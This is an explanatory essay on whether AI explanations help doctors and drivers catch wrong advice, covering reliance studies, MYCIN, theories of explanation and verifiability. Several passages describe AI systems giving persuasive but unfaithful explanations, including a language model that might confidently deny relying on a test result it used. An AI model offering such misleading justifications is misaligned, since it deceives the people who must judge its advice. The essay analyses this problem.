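# Explainable AI in medicine and self-driving cars: can explanations help people catch wrong advice?

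## What goes wrong when people act on faulty AI advice?

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field of research that tries to provide explanations with an AI system's outputs, meaning information that should show why the system produced them. MYCIN, a research program from the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could already list the hand-written rules that had contributed to a diagnosis, so a doctor could point to a rule that seemed wrong. Most current systems have no such rules. They learn from examples, and their behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training. The engineers who built them often cannot tell why a system labelled one chest X-ray as pneumonia and the next as healthy.

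In both medicine and driving, a wrong AI output can injure someone before anybody notices the mistake, but the person receiving the output is in a very different position in each.

In a clinic, the person acting on the advice is usually a doctor with a patient waiting. A program suggests a diagnosis based on a scan, test results or the conversation itself. The doctor then has a few minutes to accept the suggestion or look further by asking the patient another question, ordering another test or calling a colleague. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested a voice-based assistant of this kind, which supports the doctor during the consultation.

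A driver may have only seconds to correct a driver-assistance system's mistake. The system steers and brakes, but the driver is still responsible for watching the road and taking over, and at 100 kilometres an hour the car travels about 28 metres for every second the driver spends deciding. A passenger in a driverless taxi has no controls to take over. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, reported that Tesla's own data showed driver assistance was engaged when one of its cars crossed a highway median and killed a man, though this does not establish that the system caused the crash. US regulators have conducted nearly 50 special investigations into Tesla crashes involving driver assistance since 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026).

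### Right and wrong advice, followed and rejected

In both medicine and driving, advice here means any output that a person can follow or reject, such as a suggested diagnosis, a risk category or a manoeuvre. A self-driving car carries out its own advice, so the driver follows it by leaving the controls alone and rejects it by braking or steering. Advice can be right or wrong, and the person can follow or reject it, so there are four possible outcomes.

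| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Appropriate reliance. A doctor suspects a strained muscle; the program suggests a blood clot in the lung; the doctor orders a scan and finds the clot. On the road, the car slows for a cyclist whom the driver has not seen, and the driver lets it slow. | Underreliance. The doctor dismisses the suggested clot and sends the patient home with it. On the road, the driver sees no reason for the car to slow and presses the accelerator. |
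| The advice is wrong | Overreliance. The doctor suspects a clot, the program suggests a strained muscle, and the doctor drops a suspicion that was correct. On the road, the car drifts towards the median and the driver leaves it to steer. | Appropriate reliance. The doctor keeps to the suspicion, orders the scan and finds the clot. On the road, the driver notices the drift and steers back. |

Underreliance gets less attention than overreliance, but it can also lead to deaths. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024), a paper mainly about overreliance, gives the example of a doctor who fails to prevent a death because they reject an accurate AI diagnosis.

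Appropriate reliance covers two cells of the table, accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, and a person has to do both. Suppose a program is right in 95 cases out of 100. A doctor who always follows it will also be right 95 times, which may well be better than the doctor would do alone, but will catch none of the five errors. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, call this mere compliance. They also distinguish reliance from trust. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while reliance is what the person does with a given piece of advice. Someone may distrust a system but have to use it anyway, or think highly of it and still catch its mistakes.

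Many researchers use a narrower count that starts from the person's own first answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the version that Schemmer and colleagues proposed, which records overreliance only when a person who was right at first receives wrong advice and changes the answer. It excludes people who were already wrong before they received wrong advice, since the advice did no additional damage. This isolates the effect of the advice, but it requires an experiment in which people commit to an answer before they see the machine's advice, which seldom happens in clinics or cars.

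Real accidents also don't always fit into one cell of the table. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The car's driver assistance was in use, according to early reports. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious crashes in the United States, then found that the driver had overridden the system, Campbell (2026) reported in July in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*. The driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. This looks like underreliance, but the finding doesn't establish whether the system would have driven correctly if left alone. Placing a case in the table requires knowing both the right action and what the system would have done, and the driver knows neither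 for certain.

### Why people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. It is one cause of overreliance, but a doctor can also follow wrong advice after checking it carefully and missing the flaw. Researchers first described the bias in aviation. Article 14 of the EU AI Act now requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that helps the people overseeing them stay aware of a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output.

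Accurate systems can make the problem worse. When a model rarely errs, clinicians may become less vigilant and miss the few errors it does make, according to a brief from AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality. Checking every suggestion carefully takes time, and on most days clinicians would find no errors.

Wrong suggestions can mislead even very experienced specialists. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with a suggested rating beside each image. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was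 wrong. Very experienced readers did much better with wrong suggestions, but still rated only 45.5% of those images correctly, compared with 82.3% when the suggestion was right. Hospitals would soon stop using a real product that erred on 12 of 40 images, so these figures do not show how often wrong suggestions cause harm in practice.

### Doctors who had the evidence in front of them

The radiologists had to weigh their own reading of an image against the machine's. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians clearer evidence by showing them which patients got better. They recruited doctors through an online survey platform and, after exclusions, had 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. Each doctor treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease, using a drug not yet proven to work. The doctors were told that an AI system had classified every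 patient as having high or low sensitivity to the drug, and 30 patients had each label. For each patient, the doctor saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and learned at once whether the patient had recovered.

In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it was useless for everybody. At the end, the doctors rated how well the drug worked for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

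| | Patients labelled highly sensitive | Patients labelled lowly sensitive | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share who received the drug | 89.3% | 55.7% | 0.91 |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 | 0.70 |
| Experiment 2: share who received the drug | 78.3% | 36.8% | 0.95 |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0.69 |

The effect size here is the average gap between the two labels divided by how much that gap varied from doctor to doctor. All four effect sizes are substantial. In the first experiment, the average doctor withheld a working drug from about 13 of the 30 patients labelled lowly sensitive and from three of the others. At the recovery rates the researchers had programmed, those ten extra untreated patients meant about five fewer recoveries per doctor.

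Part of the mistake is understandable. The doctors gave the drug more often to patients with the favourable label, so more of those patients recovered (about 65%, against 48% of the others, at the average treatment rates of the first experiment). A doctor who compared only the two groups' overall recovery rates would have thought the label was right, even though the doctor's own prescribing had caused the difference. Avoiding this error requires comparing treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other, and the doctors had the figures to do so.

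That cannot be the full explanation, because in the second experiment 70% of patients in both groups recovered, regardless of how the doctors prescribed. The ratings still differed by 20 points, and both were far above zero. Chance would distort any one doctor's tally of 60 patients, but it would not skew the tallies of more than a hundred doctors in the same direction.

In the first experiment, neither the doctors' general attitudes to AI nor how reliable they judged this system to be predicted how often they gave the drug. This supports the distinction between trust and reliance, although the researchers acknowledge that a questionnaire may miss attitudes that people do not report.

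Vinas and colleagues concede that the doctors may have been sensible to follow the label. The disease was invented, so no medical knowledge applied to it, and nobody had told the doctors whether the classifier had passed any tests. Medical training also teaches people to keep to established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This reasoning justifies the prescribing better than the ratings. A doctor may reasonably follow a protocol while treating patients, but the doctors were finally asked how well the drug had worked, which they could judge from the outcomes they had just seen. The study also relied on participants to report their own profession, though the platform had screened for it. The same team had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public. No group in either of the new experiments received its labels from a human source, so the design cannot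 show whether the word "AI" mattered.

### Training did not remove the problem

The doctors in those experiments knew nothing about the system that advised them. By contrast, a randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference materials. The recommendations were unaltered for 22 physicians, while the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six for the other 22. About 70% of the physicians in each group chose to look at the recommendations, according to the summary in NEJM Clinician.

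The main outcome was a score for both the reasoning and the answer. According to the trial's registration, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), *Trust or Verify?*, participants earned points for naming up to three plausible diagnoses, giving the findings for and against each, choosing a leading diagnosis, and proposing sensible next steps. Three physicians scored the responses without knowing who had received which advice.

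Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed set. After adjustment, the loss was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted loss of 18.3 points. The recommendations were wrong in only half the second group's cases, and some physicians never opened them, so the loss from reading a wrong one was presumably larger than these averages. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but that matters little to the result because the researchers inserted the errors themselves.

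However, the trial had no group that worked without AI. Physicians who recognized and ignored a false recommendation still lacked the help that a correct one would have given, so they would probably have scored somewhat lower than the other group even without being misled. The 14-point difference therefore combines the effect of lacking correct advice with the effect of being misled by false advice, and the trial does not show how large each effect was.

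Recording people's answers before they see AI advice makes it possible to tell whether they later abandon a right answer for a wrong one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing an AI system's answer. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. By that count, the advice did much more good than harm. A safeguard would need to prevent the 23 new errors without losing the 110 corrections.

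### What explanations were supposed to do

When an AI gives a suggestion without an explanation, a doctor can see whether it matches their own judgment, but if it doesn't, nothing on the screen helps them decide which is wrong. Explanations were supposed to reduce both overreliance and underreliance by showing users what a suggestion was based on, so that they could follow sound advice and reject the rest. For example, a radiologist who learned that an AI had based a finding of pneumonia on a hospital's marker in the corner of the film, and not on the lungs, would know to reject the finding.

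Designers have tried four main ways of explaining a model's advice. A heat map colours the parts of an image said to have influenced the model most, such as a patch of one lung. A feature attribution scores each input, so a doctor might see that a patient's age raised the estimated risk while blood pressure lowered it. Similar past cases let a doctor compare the new patient with earlier ones whose diagnosis is known, for instance through photographs of moles with their biopsy results. Written reasons are sentences a language model generates to explain its answer. Researchers call them a reasoning trace or chain of thought when the model writes them before or alongside the answer, and some experimental driving models produce them together with the car's planned path.

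The type of explanation can affect how people use AI advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people who saw examples followed correct advice more often than people who saw feature scores, but were worse at resisting wrong advice. The review *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) judged that appropriate reliance had been hard to achieve, and cited several experiments in which explanations had made reliance worse.

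People want explanations of AI systems for at least four purposes, and whether an explanation succeeds depends on the purpose. A developer debugging a model wants to find recurring faults, and can spend weeks going through thousands of outputs whose right answers are already known. An explanation that is rough and often misleading about single cases can still be useful to the developer, because a pattern will appear across many outputs.

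*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in the United States in crashes that involved Teslas stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla had redacted the reports to remove the reasons the cars stopped. An explanation would come too late for the people who died, but it could let investigators establish who was responsible and whether other cars have the same fault.

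A patient may want reasons simply as a matter of respect. If a classifier marks someone as unlikely to benefit from a drug, that person can fairly ask why, even when the classification is correct and the answer will change nothing.

The remaining purpose, and the main concern here, is to catch an error in the case at hand before anyone acts on it. This is the most demanding of the four purposes because the doctor or driver has only one case to go on, has no correct answer to check against, and must decide within minutes or seconds whether the advice is wrong.

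## What would it mean for a machine to explain itself as a person does?

A doctor who doubts a colleague's diagnosis can ask for the reasons, object to one of them and ask again. Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to build AI systems that doctors could question in the same way.

### From MYCIN to DARPA

MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging tool. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by the program's developers, describes how Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the rule MYCIN was applying, written in the programming language Lisp. The team soon realized that an English translation would be useful to physicians too. When they later surveyed 200 physicians, the physicians rated good explanations as the most important requirement for a clinical advice program.

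By 1976, a doctor could respond to any of MYCIN's questions by typing WHY. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce a consultation in which one question was whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital. The doctor typed WHY, and MYCIN printed the rule that depended on the answer. The program had already established how the bacterium reacted to a standard stain, that it was rod-shaped, and that it could live with or without oxygen. If, in addition, the patient had caught the infection outside hospital, the rule treated these facts as "strongly suggestive evidence" (0.8 on a scale up to 1) for a particular family of bacteria. Typing WHY again displayed the next rule, which used the family to identify the organism. Typing HOW showed where a fact had come from. MYCIN named another rule as the source of the oxygen result, but for the stain it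 printed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

These explanations were faithful, meaning they showed what had determined the output. MYCIN recorded every goal it pursued and every rule it tried, and the two commands moved up and down that record.

Even so, a doctor could know which rule MYCIN had used and still not know whether to follow it. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug builds up in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN contained no record of this, so it could only print the rule. If a young patient is dangerously ill and no other drug would be effective, the doctor needs to know the reason for the rule to decide whether to use tetracycline despite the damage to the teeth. MYCIN also treated each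 question separately, so the doctor could not refer back to an earlier answer.

Systems that learn from examples have no list of rules to print. In May 2017, DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched a four-year programme on explainable AI. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe eleven teams that built systems and a twelfth that studied the psychology of explanation. The programme's designers wanted users to know why a system had not done something else, when it would fail and when to trust it. They planned experiments in which people did the same task with and without explanations.

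A DARPA summary of these user studies, published by the National Academies, covers 12,700 participants. People preferred systems that explained their decisions, and explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong. But they helped only if the task was difficult enough, and the effort of interpreting them could make people perform worse. The teams worked on problems as different as searching video and directing simulated vehicles, so we cannot tell from the summary whether a doctor with a patient waiting would benefit.

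Davey (2017), in *Explainable AI*, describes the computer scientist Dan Weld's more specific plan for doctors. Weld was concerned about errors that a system makes with high confidence because its training examples left something out. A program that has seen only brown and black dogs may classify a white dog as something else and report near certainty. Programmers can make a system request help when it is uncertain, but that does not catch these errors. Weld wanted to build a second AI system that would study a finished diagnostic program, learn where it was likely to fail and discuss those likely failures with the doctor. This was a research goal, and Davey reports no trial with doctors.

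### What people expect when they ask why

Miller (2017) writes in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that most researchers in explainable AI had relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to find out how people explain things to each other. According to this research, everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and causal, and people fit them to what the listener already knows.

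To explain itself as a person does, a diagnostic assistant would have to answer a doctor who asks, "Why pneumonia and not heart failure?" A driverless taxi would have to answer a passenger who asks, "Why did you brake and not change lanes?"

Both questions contrast what happened with an alternative that the person expected. Miller calls these the fact and the foil. A good answer cites a difference between the two. Suppose the assistant answers that the patient is breathless and the X-ray shows a shadow on the lungs. This is true but doesn't help, because heart failure can cause both. A better answer is that the shadow fills one lobe of one lung and the patient has a high fever. The taxi could answer that a lorry had stopped ahead, but that was as good a reason to change lanes as to brake. The passenger needs to know that there was a van alongside.

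People often don't say which alternative, or foil, they have in mind, so the answer may address the wrong one. A doctor who asks only "Why pneumonia?" may be thinking of a blood clot in the lung. An answer that rules out heart failure by pointing to a fever and a shadow in one place is much less useful to this doctor, because a clot can also cause both.

The good answers are also short. The assistant may have processed the patient's age, pulse and thirty blood results, and the taxi had data on the wet road and every other vehicle in view, but people rarely want the complete list of causes. Miller found that they are good at picking one or two, although biases affect which ones they pick.

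People find causes more satisfying than statistics as explanations. The assistant could report that most patients with these findings turn out to have pneumonia, but a doctor would learn more from the mechanism: an infection has inflamed one lobe and filled it with fluid, whereas a failing heart usually causes fluid to collect in both lungs. In the taxi's case, the cause is that the van was in the space the taxi would have moved into.

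However, it is easy to confuse the mechanism that explains the patient's lungs with the reason the program produced the word "pneumonia". When a human colleague talks about lobes and fluid, we usually assume that those findings led to the diagnosis. A program could print the same correct account after relying on a hospital's marker in the corner of the film. Similarly, there may really have been a van beside the taxi, even though the software never considered changing lanes. Miller uses "justification" for an argument that a decision is good, which need not describe how anyone reached it.

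A good answer also depends on who is asking. A passenger who was reading when the taxi braked needs to hear about the lorry first, while one who was watching the road only needs to hear about the van. A heart specialist will understand that the patient's BNP is normal, but the patient will probably need to hear that BNP is a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain.

In a conversation, the listener can correct the explainer's bad guess about what they know or want. The specialist might object that this patient is severely obese, which lowers BNP, and ask whether the assistant would still favour pneumonia without the BNP result. The passenger might ask whether the taxi would have changed lanes if the van had been 20 metres further back. By then the car has braked, so the answer can only affect what the passenger thinks of the next ride.

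### Explanation as help with a decision

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) expresses this idea of fitting an explanation to the listener mathematically. It treats an explanation as a message about causes, which a speaker chooses based on what the listener will do after hearing it.

In one of their examples, a house with a thatched roof burns down during a drought. A neighbour, Bob, also has a thatched roof and is wondering whether to replace it. He knows about the thatch and the drought, but not whether either can cause a fire. If the speaker blames the thatch, Bob learns that thatch can cause a fire, so he should replace his roof. If the speaker blames the drought, Bob still doesn't know whether thatch is dangerous. Both explanations may be true, but the first is more useful to him.

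The value of a message *m* is the difference it makes to how well the listener can expect to do:

Goodness(*m*) = Σ π(*a* | *m*) R(*a*) − Σ π₀(*a*) R(*a*)

R(*a*) is how good action *a* would be in the actual situation. The listener takes that action with probability π(*a* | *m*) after hearing the message *m*, and with probability π₀(*a*) without it. Each sum is over all available actions.

Suppose the right treatment is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Before the assistant explains its advice, a doctor has a 30% chance of treating for pneumonia and a 70% chance of treating for heart failure. The explanation changes these chances to 90% and 10%. If the patient has pneumonia, the explanation is worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If the patient has heart failure, it is worth 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6, and the doctor would have done better without it. The explanation may be equally clear and human in both cases.

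In their examples, Harding and colleagues assume that the speaker knows the true situation and wants only to help the listener. They note that later work could drop both assumptions. Work on catching errors would have to drop the first, because an AI system that gives wrong advice does not have the correct information to pass on.

### People are poor witnesses to their own reasons

Human explanations are also a doubtful model to copy. People often don't know why they did something but give a reason anyway, which psychologists call confabulation. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were in fact identical. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them gave its position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly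 whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis makes a similar point in *AI, Explain Yourself*, published in Communications of the ACM. After recognizing a cat, people may mention its pointy ears and tail, Davis said, but this "doesn't actually explain why you recognized it as a cat". Clancey found that physicians very often could not explain why the rules they believed and followed were correct. A machine that learns to explain itself from human examples is therefore learning partly from people who did not know their own reasons.

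Listeners can also overestimate how well they understand an explanation. Rozenblit and Keil, in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. After writing out, step by step, how some of the devices worked, most participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. A doctor who has read a fluent paragraph about a diagnosis may overestimate their understanding in the same way, and a questionnaire on whether the explanation was clear would not detect it. DARPA's evaluators planned a better measure, which was to ask users to predict what the system would do next.

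Selection makes human explanations easy to follow, but it can also hide errors. Suppose the patient in the first conversation has swollen ankles, a common sign of heart failure. An answer that cites the fever and the single lobe is brief, contrastive and true, but it omits the finding most likely to make the doctor reconsider. Miller recognized that the explainer and the listener may want different things. If a designer wants users to trust a system, a convincing explanation may work better than the true cause. Miller has since proposed that systems should show evidence for and against each option instead of defending one. MYCIN's developers also listed persuasion among their aims, though they thought that doctors, who are responsible for the outcome, should understand the basis of the advice as well.

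People can also convince themselves that an explanation makes sense. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) describes an experiment in which eleven AI professionals at Microsoft used two popular tools that explain models with charts. They tended to trust the tools too much and misread the charts, even when the researchers had manipulated the output so that the explanations made no sense. A survey of about 200 machine-learning professionals found similar confusion. Harmanpreet Kaur, who worked on the study, was surprised to see people invent stories to explain oddities in the data. The experiment was very small, but its participants were specialists, and most doctors and passengers know far less about how such models work.

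### A game-playing program with human-sounding reasons

Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology set out to generate human-sounding reasons. The idea came to Ehsan during a test ride in a self-driving Uber, according to MIT Technology Review. A screen showed passengers the road as the car detected it, with hazards in orange and red. Ehsan found the picture more strange than reassuring and wondered what it would be like if the car could explain itself. *Rationalization* (2017) defined the team's method as explaining a program's behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior".

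Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, applied the method to Frogger, an arcade game in which the player moves a frog across a busy road and then a river of floating logs. Sixty people played the game and explained their moves aloud, with a ten-second pause after each one, while software transcribed what they said. The researchers collected more than 2,000 moves with explanations. They then trained a neural network, of a type usually used for translation, to turn the state of the game and the latest move into a sentence. For a step to the right, for example, it might mention cars to the left and in front. The researchers acknowledged that such sentences do not necessarily reveal how a program made its decision. They had given up some accuracy for speed and for language that non-experts could understand.

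One of the two versions of the sentence generator received only the 7 × 7 block of squares around the frog, which is enough for a program to learn to play well. The other received the whole board and produced longer reasons that seemed to involve planning ahead.

In the first study, 128 people watched videos of five moves and rated three reasons for each: one from the generator, one that a human player had given for the move, and one picked at random from the players' comments. They rated how much each reason justified the move, helped them understand it, sounded human and gave them confidence in the frog's abilities. The generated reasons scored better than the random ones on all four measures but worse than the human ones. A few participants took spelling mistakes as a sign that a person had written the reason.

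In the second study, another 65 people compared the two versions directly.

| Question | Preferred reasons from nearby squares | Preferred reasons from the whole board |
|---|---|---|
| Which gives more confidence in the program? | 15 | 48 |
| Which would you want from a robot that had just made a mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which would you want from a robot that had done something unexpected but not wrong? | 18 | 45 |

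Participants liked the whole-board reasons because they showed foresight. But if the program that plays the game receives only the nearby squares, a reason based on the whole board may mention a log that the program had no information about. People could therefore prefer the less faithful explanation without being able to tell from its wording that it was less faithful.

These studies could not show whether this happened, because human players made the moves in the videos, so there was no machine decision for the sentences to report correctly or incorrectly. Participants rated how convincing a reason sounded, but they did not have to use one to spot a bad move. They also learned from the question about a robot's mistake that there had been a mistake, which a doctor would need to find out.

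Riedl has defended explanations that do not describe a program's actual workings. When the Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, commentators talked about what AlphaGo was seeing and thinking. Riedl told MIT Technology Review that AlphaGo did not work that way, but that the commentary was still essential to understanding the game. That is a good argument for spectators, but a doctor deciding whether to follow a recommendation needs more than a plausible commentary on it.

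### Asking follow-up questions

The best argument for human-like explanation is that people can question it. A fixed explanation contains only what its designer or the system selected, but in a conversation the doctor can ask about something it left out, such as swollen ankles. Follow-up questions can also uncover simple mistakes. A doctor who had entered the wrong stain result in MYCIN could have typed HOW and traced the conclusion back to that entry. MYCIN could not use earlier parts of a conversation to interpret the next question, which was one of its main limitations, but current language models can.

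Language models also lack one of MYCIN's strengths. MYCIN answered a follow-up question from the same record it had used for its first answer. A language model generates new text, which may be no more faithful than the text it is supposed to clarify. A doctor who asks whether the BNP result mattered could receive a confident "no" from a model that had relied on it.

Changing the case is a safer way to learn what influenced the model's suggestion than asking the model. The doctor can delete the BNP result and run the program again. If the suggestion switches to heart failure, the result mattered, whatever the model wrote about it. This test does not establish which diagnosis is correct, and some researchers argue that an explanation helps only if it lets the user check that. The test also takes more time than a driver has.

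The doctor must also suspect a problem before knowing what to ask or which result to delete. In Weld's example, a user who did not know that the training photographs included only brown and black dogs would have no reason to ask about white ones. The second system would have had to provide that information without being asked.

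## What must an explanation contain for its user to catch an error?

To catch errors, people have to follow right advice more often than wrong advice. An explanation can instead make all advice more convincing, so people follow more of it, whether right or wrong. Their results may still improve, and the explanation can then seem to help them catch errors even if it doesn't.

### How accuracy can rise while people catch fewer errors

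Suppose a program suggests a diagnosis for each of 100 patients, choosing from several possible illnesses, and gets 80 right. Whenever the doctor does not simply follow the suggestion, they make their own diagnosis, which is right 60% of the time.

At first the program gives no explanations, and the doctor follows 80% of its suggestions, whether they are right or wrong, which produces 64 correct diagnoses and 16 incorrect ones. The doctor decides the other 20 cases alone and gets 12 of them right, for a total of 76 correct diagnoses.

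The program then adds a persuasive explanation, and the doctor follows 90% of all suggestions. The number of correct diagnoses rises to 78, of which 72 come from the program and six from the doctor's own judgement. But the doctor now follows 18 of the program's 20 errors, two more than before.

A better explanation would help the doctor tell right suggestions from wrong ones. If 80 of 100 suggestions are right, and the doctor follows 90% of the right ones but only 40% of the wrong ones, the doctor responds correctly to 84 suggestions and follows eight wrong ones.

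The general formula is:

Accuracy = *h* + *p* × *r* × (1 − *h*) − (1 − *p*) × *w* × *h*

Here *p* is the share of advice that is right, *r* is the share of right advice that the person follows, *w* is the share of wrong advice they follow, and *h* is their accuracy without advice. The second term is the gain from following right advice in cases they would have got wrong, and the third is the loss from following wrong advice in cases they would have got right. In the last example, this gives 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. The formula assumes that the person's own judgement is equally good whether the program is right or wrong, but cases the program gets wrong may well be harder for the doctor too.

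If people follow the same share *f* of right and wrong advice, the formula simplifies to *h* + *f* × (*p* − *h*). Following more advice therefore raises accuracy whenever the program is more accurate than the person, even if the person cannot tell good advice from bad. Schoeffer's *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* makes the same point. A doctor who followed all the advice would score 80%, and only the doctor with the better explanation beats that. Researchers call this complementary performance, meaning the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

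Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. Suppose the program tends to err by sending sick patients home, while the doctor usually errs by ordering unnecessary tests. The last column of this table counts each program error that the doctor follows as three times as harmful as any other mistake.

| | Correct diagnoses | Program's errors followed | Other mistakes | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
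| Doctor ignores the program | 60 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Doctor follows 80% of all advice | 76 | 16 | 8 | 56 |
| Doctor follows 90% of all advice | 78 | 18 | 4 | 58 |
| Doctor follows all advice | 80 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Doctor follows 90% of right and 40% of wrong advice | 84 | 8 | 8 | 32 |

In the first four rows, harm rises with accuracy. The persuasive explanation is worse than no explanation if following wrong advice does more than twice the harm of another mistake.

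The overall rate at which people follow advice is no better as a measure. The doctor without explanations and the doctor with the better explanation both follow 80 of the 100 suggestions, so a hospital that recorded only how often doctors agreed with the program could not tell them apart. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes the general point that a given rate of following is compatible with a range of accuracies. In this example, a doctor who follows 80 suggestions could have an accuracy anywhere from 72% to 92%, depending on which 80 they are.

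### Explanations that let people check the answer

A later paper, Raymond Fok and Dan Weld's *In Search of Verifiability*, argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check whether the advice is correct. On this view, knowing how a program reached its advice is not enough, as MYCIN's tetracycline rule shows.

Their main example is a maze. A program says that a path leads from the entrance to the exit. A person given only that answer must either trust the program or solve the maze. If the program also draws the path, the person can trace it, and a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves the program right. The person can accept those answers and spend time only on the mazes where the drawn path fails. The two together may then do better than either alone, even if the program makes more mistakes than the person.

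Computer science has many problems like this, such as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. For the hardest networks, finding such a colouring may take time that grows exponentially with the number of points, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once. Computer scientists call a solution that is easy to check a certificate, and Fok and Weld compare a useful explanation to one.

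Certificates have limits, even in mazes. If the drawn path crosses a wall, the maze may still have another path that the program did not find. If the program's answer is that there is no path, it has nothing to draw. And if the person has to choose the nearest of three exits, a path to one exit does not show that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help, because the person could compare their lengths. But the person would still have to trust that the program had found the shortest paths.

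An explanation that highlights part of a text can help users check the answer to one question but mislead them on another. A program asked where Einstein was born can answer "Ulm" and highlight the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. A program asked whether a film review is positive can answer "yes" and highlight the reviewer's praise for the special effects, even though the review ends by calling the film terrible. Someone who reads only the highlighted words will accept the wrong answer.

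Fok and Weld compared their theory with 29 published results. In five, the explanations let people verify the AI's answer, and the person and the AI together clearly did better than either alone. One of these five used mazes, and the other four used trivia and similar questions with definite answers. In the other 24, the explanations did not allow verification. The pair did no better than the better of the two alone in 21 of these. In the remaining three, the pair did better, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing.

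The match is perfect, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public, and the successful experiments differ from the others in many ways besides verifiability. Some of the classifications are also debatable. In two experiments, participants answered multiple-choice questions about long texts and saw written reasons as explanations, but Fok and Weld classified only the one with interactive explanations as allowing verification.

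### What a doctor can check

Certificates of this kind are rare in medicine, where a biopsy result may take days and nobody can know today whether a patient will develop sepsis next week. The one clinical experiment among the 29 results, on sepsis treatment, used feature scores as explanations and found no complementary performance.

Researchers have studied a similar problem in human groups. For a member with the right answer to convince the others, they need enough information to settle the question and enough knowledge to recognize a correct solution, and the member needs the time and ability to demonstrate it. A maths puzzle usually meets these conditions, but a diagnosis based on a vague history and an unclear scan often does not, and specialists may still disagree after discussing it.

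Feature scores rarely help a doctor verify a diagnosis. If a program reports that a patient's age increased the estimated risk of pneumonia, the doctor can confirm that the patient is 82. But most 82-year-olds do not have pneumonia, so confirming the patient's age doesn't verify the diagnosis.

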